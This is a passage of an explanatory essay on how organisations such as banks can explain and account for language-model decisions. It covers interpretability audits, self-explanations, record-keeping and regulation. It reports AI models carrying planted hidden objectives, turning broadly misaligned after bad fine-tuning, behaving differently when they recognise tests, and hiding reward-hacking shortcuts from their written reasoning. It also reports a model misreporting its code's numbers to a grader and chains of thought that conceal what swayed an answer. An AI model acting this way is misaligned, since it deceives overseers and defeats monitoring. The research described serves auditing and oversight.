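Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay it, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. An agent with interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The developers had used the same game to improve the agents, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

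Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that uses two modified copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into ordinary English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Auditors using this method uncovered the planted objective 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

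These experiments all involve essentially one planted objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another model write many openings for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model, and steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

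Auditors may still need to look inside a model. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence a tool had given it. An experienced person might do better. But a forum should not assume that access to the model's activations made an audit more thorough.

Access to an earlier version of a model can also help a great deal. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares how likely a model is to produce particular words before and after further training. Applied to a replica of the model from the original game, this method found words related to at least a third of the 52 planted biases. For example, the retrained model was more likely to produce colour words when given Spanish text, and one of the planted biases was a tendency to use colour words in Spanish answers.

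### A villain in the training data

OpenAI studied a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training it on wrong advice about subjects from health to personal finance, using 6,000 examples for each subject. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

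To find the cause, the researchers recorded the model's activations on 44 test questions before and after the training. A sparse autoencoder divided the activations into 2.1 million features. The researchers steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the "toxic persona" feature, because it was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the badly trained models reduced their misbehaviour. They favour the explanation that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. In their view, training the model to give bad advice, as a villain would, strengthened its tendency to act like one in general.

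The feature could also serve as a warning. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity rose substantially, although the model still scored 0% for misbehaviour on the test questions. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. It was also easy to undo, as training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1% in a model that had been trained on insecure code.

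This result is relevant to a bank that retrains an assistant on its own old emails, but perhaps not alarming, because the researchers produced the bad advice by telling a language model to be wrong. Training on human-written text caused broad misbehaviour only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Wang and colleagues also admit that they had an easy case. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, could provoke it at will, and compared two versions of the model separated by a short period of training. When they repeated the first step with only the training examples and no test questions, the main persona features were still among the 100 that had increased most, but someone would have had to pick them out.

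Two later studies address whether the feature causes misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before the training that misaligns the model, because earlier work had found them in models that were already misaligned, where they might only reflect the misalignment. It also compares every intervention with a random one of the same size, which is necessary to tell whether any intervention of that size would have had a similar effect.

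Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose parameters anyone can download. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of their answers, and returned badly trained models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits OpenAI's explanation fairly well.

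### Use on working products

By 2026 Anthropic was using natural language autoencoders in its pre-release checks of Claude models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the method helped researchers find the training data responsible. Tracing unexpected behaviour to a cause that somebody can remove is close to what accountability requires.

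Anthropic also used the method to check whether its safety tests were realistic. One test examined whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. The English descriptions of its activations showed signs that it recognised it was being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned this in its output. The figure was 26% for a standard set of programming problems and under 1% for real conversations with users. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good test results overstate how well it will behave with customers. These figures don't show that Claude behaves better in such cases, but a regulator who relies on test results would want to know about them.

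The two largest groups doing this work have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety within 18 months, including monitoring models' activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more.

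There is much less to report outside the AI companies. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, presented what they believed was the first application of its kind in finance, where banks use language models for tasks from chatbots to regulatory compliance. Tatsat was still promoting the approach at a conference in April 2026, according to notes by Bochman (2026) in *Beyond the black box*. Their work is research and is not evidence that Barclays monitors a live product this way.

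### Objections

The most serious objection is that the methods reveal only part of a model, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant has a hidden objective. It commissions an audit that would detect such an objective 15% of the time if there were one, and would never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6%. Even with a 58% detection rate, it would fall only to 4.5%. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find problems using their methods is very modest evidence of safety.

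Partial coverage weakens a positive finding much less than a negative one. The California experiment remains good evidence about the Dallas prompt, whatever else was happening in the model. An organisation can therefore put more weight on "we found this cause and removing it worked" than on "we looked and found no cause".

People also supply the labels, and may see what they expect. In the Dallas example, one of the Texas features was most active in text about the state's laws and government, which had little to do with the question. "Toxic persona" is likewise a person's interpretation of a list of numbers. Steering partly tests such labels, since a bad label should lead to wrong predictions. Automatic English descriptions can replace the labels, but they can also be false. One mentioned phrases about a white jacket that were nowhere in the text. Anthropic can catch an invented detail like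 this by checking the text, but it can't check a claim about the model's motive that way, so it looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

How much work an explanation takes depends on what the organisation wants to know. Lindsey and colleagues usually needed an hour or two to understand a graph, when they could understand it at all, plus more time for the experiments. An organisation could do this for one serious complaint, but not for every reply an assistant sends. Natural language autoencoders generate hundreds of words or parts of words for every activation they describe, and Anthropic considers them impractical for reading whole long transcripts. Monitoring one known feature takes far less work. In OpenAI's experiments, the average change in a feature's activity on a single question was enough to tell the badly trained models from the others.

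All of this requires access to the model's parameters. A bank that only sends text to a provider's model and receives text back can't record or change the model's activations. It could use a model with downloadable parameters, as the researchers in Bonn and the makers of AuditBench did, and Anthropic has released its English-description tools for several such models. Otherwise, the bank has to rely on what the provider reports or persuade it to give an auditor access. The AuditBench results suggest that a bank without access should at least question its model systematically, which costs less and may reveal more.

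Even a bank with full access has to repeat some of the work when the model changes. Wang and colleagues could use one autoencoder for both versions of GPT-4o because brief retraining had changed the model's representations very little, but they warn that longer training might require different tools. Similar persona features appear in different models, so investigators of a new version know what to look for. They still have to find and test those features again, which they can do only if the provider tells them there is a new version.

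### What the bank could truthfully say

The bank can explain a scorecard completely by showing the regulator every rule and the effect of every input. The only open question is whether the rules are justified.

For an assistant built on a language model, a truthful account would be narrower. Suppose the bank retrained its assistant in March and it began giving customers reckless financial advice. After an investigation like OpenAI's, the bank might tell the regulator: "In the March version, a feature associated with villainous characters became more active. Reckless answers to our test questions rose from 0% to 8%. Suppressing the feature reduced them to 1%, and suppressing random features of the same size made no difference. We found bad advice in the training data and removed it." Each sentence reports something the bank did or measured, and an auditor with the same model could check it.

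The bank also could not say that it knows why the assistant wrote a particular sentence to a customer, unless somebody had traced that sentence and confirmed the result by intervening. It could not say that the assistant has no hidden objectives, only that it searched with a method that finds a planted objective about one time in seven, and found none. A board that hears only that the search found none will be far too reassured.

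## Can a system explain itself?

A bank that can't examine its assistant's activations can ask the assistant why it did something. Suppose the assistant reads a customer's complaint about a €40 charge and recommends against a refund. When a clerk asks for the reason, it answers within seconds that the contract allows the charge. No other kind of explanation takes so little effort to get or is so easy to read. But the clerk needs to know whether the contract influenced the recommendation, and the assistant could give the same answer even if it didn't.

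Language models can produce three kinds of account of themselves: a chain of thought, an explanation after the event, and a report on an internal state. They produce all three by predicting one piece of text after another.

A chain of thought is text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. The text can therefore help produce the answer or action. But the model may also use information that it never writes down, or write steps that have no effect on the answer or action.

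An explanation written after an answer can't have produced that answer. The model processes the conversation so far, including its own answer, and continues with text that fits the request for an explanation. The calculations that produced the answer may influence this text, but nothing ensures that they do.

A report on an internal state describes something in the model at that moment, such as how certain it is. The report is faithful only if it depends on that state. But a model can write "I'm fairly sure" just because people often write it.

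The fluency of these explanations is not evidence that they are faithful. Models learn to write explanations from human text, in which people often show their working and defend their decisions. Developers then train them further to give answers that people like. Neither kind of training compares an explanation with the computation it describes. Researchers still often treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also regarded them as a way to make models interpretable. Among medical papers, the figure was 16 out of 42.

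### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had worked this out, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Their attribution graph instead showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other calculated only the last digit exactly, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95.

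The explanation describes a valid way to add, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the model had used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add separately, as training adjusted its parameters to produce the right sums.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful too. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that involved the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. In another, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards from the user's 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, then presented this figure as a step towards the answer.

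When the researchers changed the figure the user suggested, the model's written working changed to reach the new figure. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can change a user's suggestion without access to the model's parameters, so they can run such tests on thousands of questions. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added biasing details to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These details systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

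The main study is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, which used six types of hint. Young repeated the design on other models, as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
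4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but switches to C when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Only the hint has changed, so it very probably caused the switch. If the model's chain of thought gives only chemical reasons for C, it leaves out this probable cause.

Young reports that in the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not a sign that the hint was disclosed. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models used a hint in the question but wrote that they saw none.

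Young's own experiment covered 12 models with downloadable parameters. In 10,276 cases a hint changed the answer, and the chain of thought acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the size of the model made little difference. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
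| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged social pressure, such as an expert's view, less often than rule-breaking, such as using a stolen answer key. This is a concern for a bank, because a supervisor's opinion in a customer's file is more like the expert's view.

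These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests this is because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The counting method also matters, as one that began with a keyword search found that models acknowledged the expert 97.3% of the time. The 53.9% in the table comes from another language model, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the expert, since a chain of thought can mention the expert and still give chemistry as the reason for the answer.

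The final answers disclosed much less. A keyword search found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Many deployers see only the answer. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, the service returns only the final output by default, but developers can switch on summaries of the reasoning.

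*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that some apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. This is fair, because every explanation leaves something out. But if the supervisor's note changed the recommendation, the customer would consider its omission serious.

The hints are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might argue for "yes" when asked whether X is larger than Y, and again when asked whether Y is larger than X. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

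### When the model has to write things down

A model can follow an expert's suggestion without writing anything about it, but it may not be able to plan a complicated action without writing out its reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR asked whether chains of thought, even if incomplete, contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR thinks it is more helpful to treat a chain of thought as a scratchpad, a tool for tasks that take memory or planning, than as the model's account of itself.

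METR gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue. When a clue was so hard to use that the model needed a chain of thought, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using the clue, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews research with similar findings, in which answers depend more on the written reasoning when a problem takes more computation.

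METR's finding is compatible with the hint experiments, because most of those hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing out its reasoning. The finding is reassuring for a bank worried about an agent planning a complicated fraud, but less so for one worried about discrimination, because a model may not need written steps to react to a customer's surname.

Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought supports monitoring. OpenAI added that the model could complete a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remained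 legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design, which reuses layers of the network to do more reasoning before it writes a word. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. Whether or not the reports are correct, newer models may not need to write out their reasoning for tasks that required it in 2025.

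Davies and Bearman want developers to regularly publish measurements, including how faithful a model's reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published only some of the five recommended measurements. Without these measurements, a bank that switches models can't tell whether the new model's reasoning is as informative as the old one's.

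### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can unintentionally make a chain of thought less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

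Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts than it was. Out of 500 shortcuts, a reviewer who relied on the reasoning would miss 56 at the start of training and 182 at the end.

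A model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by using it without writing about it. If the shortcut still earns a good score, training will tend to favour the second. Similarly, a hospital that fined nurses for reporting mistakes would probably get fewer reports, even if nurses made as many mistakes as before.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer used to calculate the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. But that run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the first run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

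This limits what an organisation can infer from a stored chain of thought, which is a record of what the model wrote. A mention of a shortcut is still a good reason to investigate, but what the organisation can conclude from the absence of one depends partly on how the provider trained the model. The text doesn't show this, so a deployer has to ask the provider whether training penalised anything the model wrote in its chain of thought.

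### Reports on internal states

Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from invention, however searching the questions. Lindsey therefore changed a model's internal state and tested whether its reports reflected the change.

In these experiments, researchers steer the model towards a concept, say "ocean", during an unrelated conversation and ask whether it notices anything unusual. They chose the concept, so they know the right answer, and the concept doesn't appear in the text of the conversation.

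Models sometimes noticed the added concept and named it correctly. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, Claude succeeded only about 20% of the time under the best conditions and often added details the researchers could not verify. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant, a role it acquires in later training. In large open models, noticing a disturbance seems to be partly separate from identifying it. A model may detect that something is wrong but wrongly guess a common word such as "apple".

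If a model raises no false alarms, its report of a disturbance is informative, but its failure to report one means little. Detecting an artificial disturbance is also much simpler than identifying which of the hundreds of facts in a customer's file led to a recommendation, so a model could detect disturbances well and still give the wrong reason for refusing a refund.

### Testing the assistant's reason

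The clerk who asked about the €40 charge can treat the assistant's reply as a hypothesis. If the contract was the reason, removing the clause that allows the charge should change the recommendation. She can run the case 20 times with the clause and 20 times without it. If the assistant recommends against a refund 19 times with the clause and 18 times without it, the clause made little or no difference.

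She then notices that a supervisor described the customer in the file as "a regular complainer", a remark the assistant never mentioned. When she puts the clause back and deletes the remark, the assistant recommends against a refund only 4 times out of 20, which shows that the remark was a cause.

Such tests can fail if the clause and the remark were each enough to cause a refusal, because she would see no change unless she removed both.

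*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments of this kind to evaluate models' explanations, and finds unfaithful chains of thought without planting hints. It also finds cases where the chain of thought gives no false reason, but nobody could have used it to predict what the model would do.

When a model has produced something people can inspect, they can compare it directly with the model's explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered opportunities to cheat. The model described its solutions so convincingly that the grader seemed to have wrongly marked honest work as cheating. But the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported by enough to matter. The post presents its findings as tentative and based on only a couple of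 days' work, but anyone who read the code could see the mismatch.

A self-explanation can save the clerk time by suggesting what to test first. If a chain of thought mentions a customer's ethnicity, the bank should investigate straight away. Staff can also check the reasoning for misquotations of the contract and arithmetic errors, which are worth correcting even if they did not affect the recommendation.

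But the bank should not tell a regulator that ethnicity played no part just because the assistant's reasoning never mentions it. To support that claim, the bank would have to change the names and other signs of ethnicity in many files and compare the recommendations. It also should not tell the customer that the assistant's stated reason caused the refusal until someone has tested that reason. In this case, it would have told her the cause was a clause in her contract, when the real cause was a supervisor's remark.

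## The records an organisation needs and who holds them

The clerk could test the assistant's stated reason because nothing had changed since it made its recommendation. Suppose nobody had run those tests, the bank refused to refund the €40, and the customer went to an ombudsman eight months later. By then the provider may have updated the model, someone may have deleted the supervisor's remark from the file, and the clerk may have left. The bank can explain the refusal only if it has traceability, meaning it can reconstruct from its records which versions, data, settings and people produced an outcome.

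### One refused refund

The model was only one part of the application that refused her. Suppose that in March the software combined her message with the bank's instructions and with documents it had found in a search. The model read all this and scored the complaint 57 out of 100. Because the bank refunded only complaints that scored 60 or more, the software drafted a refusal. A filter checked the wording, and the clerk approved the letter. A gap in the records of any of these steps leaves a question that nobody can answer:

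| If the bank has no record of | it cannot find out |
|---|---|
| the input | whether the file contained the supervisor's remark in March |
| the model version | whether the score came from a model with a known fault |
| the prompt | whether the instructions told the model to discourage refunds |
| the retrieved documents | whether the model read her contract or an older one |
| the settings | how much chance affected the score |
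| the threshold | whether a score of 57 should have led to a refusal |
| later processing | whether the filter changed the reason in the letter |
| human steps and approvals | whether the clerk read the file, and who could have overruled the software |

A missing record can also mislead investigators. If the bank lowered its threshold to 55 in May, running the complaint again in November could produce the same score of 57 but result in a refund. Staff who did not know about the change might conclude that the model had malfunctioned in March and spend weeks looking for the fault.

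Many companies would struggle to fill these gaps. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, Piernot points out that businesses often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but often not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing.

An agent that takes several steps needs a longer record. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, recommend logging every tool the agent calls, what the tool returns, any retries and the decisions of any safety checks. The final answer alone often does not show where two runs diverged.

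### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Even with complete records, running the complaint again may produce a different score. One reason is that language models usually choose their words partly at random. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next steps, each simplified to a single token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, passing the case to a person 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time and denies the request 2% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 increases denials to 8%, and lowering it to 0.5 cuts them to 0.1%.

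At a temperature of 1, about one customer in fifty would therefore get a denial because of the random number drawn, which is not an acceptable reason to give in response to a complaint.

The random numbers come from a formula that starts with a number called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draws exactly if the model, the text and the computer's arithmetic are also the same. Setting the temperature to zero avoids the draws, because the software then always takes the highest-scoring token.

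Neither measure prevents differences in rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can matter. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and so does adding another 0.004. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and one different token can change the rest of the text.

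Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured this effect by running the same questions at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and group size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. The competition has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers make a large difference. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding affects tokens most when their probability is between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1, so close decisions are probably the most likely to change on a rerun.

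Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on financial tasks, such as answering questions about banks' annual reports. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, but the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in only 12.5% of runs. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that models like it do not meet the requirements for regulated work. This seems too strong, because a repeatable model can repeat its mistakes. They also counted a single changed character as a difference, although a customer has more reason to care about a changed decision than about changed wording.

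Decisions do change between runs, however. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had recent models score 572 CVs seven times with identical instructions. They averaged each CV's scores to find the best five for each job, then counted how many of these were missing from the top five in a single run. On average, 29.6% (about one and a half of the five) were missing with GPT-6 Luna and 18.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol, partly because the models often gave tied scores. An organisation could therefore truthfully tell some rejected candidates that another run would have shortlisted them.

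This instability also makes discrimination harder to detect. When Ul Haq and colleagues added names or demographic labels to the CVs, GPT-6 Luna dropped between 24.5% and 50% of the candidates who had been in its top five, but reruns with unchanged CVs had altered the shortlists by a similar amount. They also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. Reruns changed only 2.9% of its shortlist places, so the researchers could detect that Asian names lowered its scores by 0.11 points compared with White names. An employer that compares only one run under each name can easily mistake chance for bias or miss a real bias.

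Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that eight runs using a dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator showed a strong effect in May 2026, and eight identical runs in June showed none. The researchers infer that OpenAI silently updated the model, but this is a single case and they could not check it against OpenAI's records. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports two tests of ChatGPT-5, two months apart and under the same model name, between which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

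According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes to its systems. Deployers can save it with every reply, which takes almost no space. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers set rules for how a model must behave, test each update against them and block any update that fails. But a deployer can block an update only if the provider lets it keep using the old version. Otherwise, its tests can only detect the change.

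Data and tools change too. If the assistant looks up charges in a live database, a rerun in November will use November's charges unless the bank saved what the database returned in March.

The bank can still account for a refusal it cannot reproduce. A log of the input, score and threshold is evidence of what happened, even if a rerun gives a different score. Staff need reruns to find out why it happened, and they can do many if the March version is still available. If the saved complaint scores below 60 in 190 of 200 runs, the refusal was typical of the system. If it scores below 60 in only 90 runs, the customer would have got her refund more often than not, and the bank should tell the ombudsman this.

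### Many hands in several companies

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the first of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability, which she called "many hands", now extends across companies. A software firm used to assemble components into a finished product. Many AI applications instead send data to services that other companies continue to run and control. In the refund case, four organisations might hold the evidence:

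| Organisation | What it might hold |
|---|---|
| Bank | The complaint, the customer's file, the threshold and the clerk's approval |
| Software vendor | The prompt template, the search settings, the retrieved documents and the filter's rules |
| Cloud service | Records of when the request ran and on which machines |
| Model provider | The exact model version, any instructions the provider added, and training and test records |

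Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what an organisation can see along this chain the "accountability horizon". The organisation may know little about companies only one or two steps away. Researchers cannot easily supply the missing information either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that relatively little work has documented who supplies whom.

This causes trouble with prompts, for example. Each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions to the model, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only its own. The bank might tell the assistant to explain its reasons fully, not knowing that the vendor has told it to keep letters under 100 words. The customer then gets a letter that leaves out the main reason, even though both instructions were reasonable.

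*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives such interactions as one reason a user may never learn of a risk. Another is that companies don't share what they know about risks, probably to protect commercial secrets. The paper suggests dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

That is a fair way to share the cost afterwards, but the customer still needs somebody to answer her, and she has a contract only with the bank. The bank therefore has to arrange access to other companies' evidence in advance. Its contracts could require suppliers to give notice of model changes, keep logs for a minimum period and help with complaints. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI services use standard contracts, at least for smaller clients. A small lender may therefore have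 to save whatever passes through its own systems. It could also run a downloadable model itself and decide when to update it.

### What to write down beforehand

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, such as logs of what it did, and records about it, which describe how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. Software can produce logs automatically, but people have to write most of the records about a system. They should do so before anything goes wrong, because someone who records a system's purpose after a complaint can choose the purpose that suits them best.

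For the bank's assistant, these records would include

- its purpose and what it must not do, because otherwise nobody can say whether a surprising output departed from the specification,
- the origins of its data, including who writes the notes in customers' files,
- test results, including the bad ones,
- known failures and what staff should do about them,
- every change, with its date and the reason for it, and
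- a named owner for each part of the application, and a successor when that person leaves.

The bank can use these records, along with the logs, the explanations and its staff's expertise, to answer for the assistant.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, wrote guidance with the Alan Turing Institute that starts from what people may want to know. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, what data went into it, whether it was fair, how safe and accurate the system is, and what effects it has. Most types have two parts. One shows that the organisation managed the system properly, and the other explains the particular result. For the refund, the data explanation would cover how the bank checked its sources and which documents the model used in March. The responsibility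 explanation should include how the customer can reach a person who can review the decision.

The EU's AI Act instead bases its record-keeping duties on the AI system. According to Chappidi and colleagues, its main duties for high-risk systems are to document a system's development, capabilities and limitations, record checks for bias and errors, and build in automatic logging. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, and providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties, among other rules, to December 2027.

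The Act might not help the customer with the €40 charge, because her bank's complaints assistant is probably not a high-risk system, although software that screens job applicants usually is. Even for high-risk systems, a deployer that kept logs for only the six-month minimum would have none to show an ombudsman after eight months. The 2024 text also specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An employer might therefore keep logs that satisfy the Act and still not know what prompt its hiring software used.

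Canadian supervisors are concerned mainly with whether a financial institution has its models under control. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The deadline is 1 May 2027, when Guideline E-23 of the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions takes effect. The Office expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, including those they buy, to rate the risk of each one and to document it from design to retirement. With such an inventory, a board could quickly identify which applications use a faulty model. But the inventory would not contain the documents given to a model before it refused a particular customer, so a Canadian bank would still need to log those separately.

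### How staff combine what they know

Even a complete set of records may need more than one person to interpret it. The engineer who understands the logs may not know why a supervisor would call someone a regular complainer, and the supervisor may be unaware that the model takes such remarks as input.

Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, studied how three organisations dealt with this. A state tax agency used AI to predict who would fall behind with land tax, a hospital tested an AI system to detect sepsis in emergency patients, and a large American company used AI to check contractors' safety policies. The researchers held 15 interviews with 11 people between 2019 and 2022, and examined documents and the systems' displays.

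In all three projects, people explained things to each other long before the software produced any explanations. Tax collectors taught data scientists what several late payments usually meant, and learned from them why a 90% probability was not a certainty. Someone who understood both sides often had to translate. At the hospital this was the clinical director, who tried to help the two groups understand each other well enough to manage without a translator.

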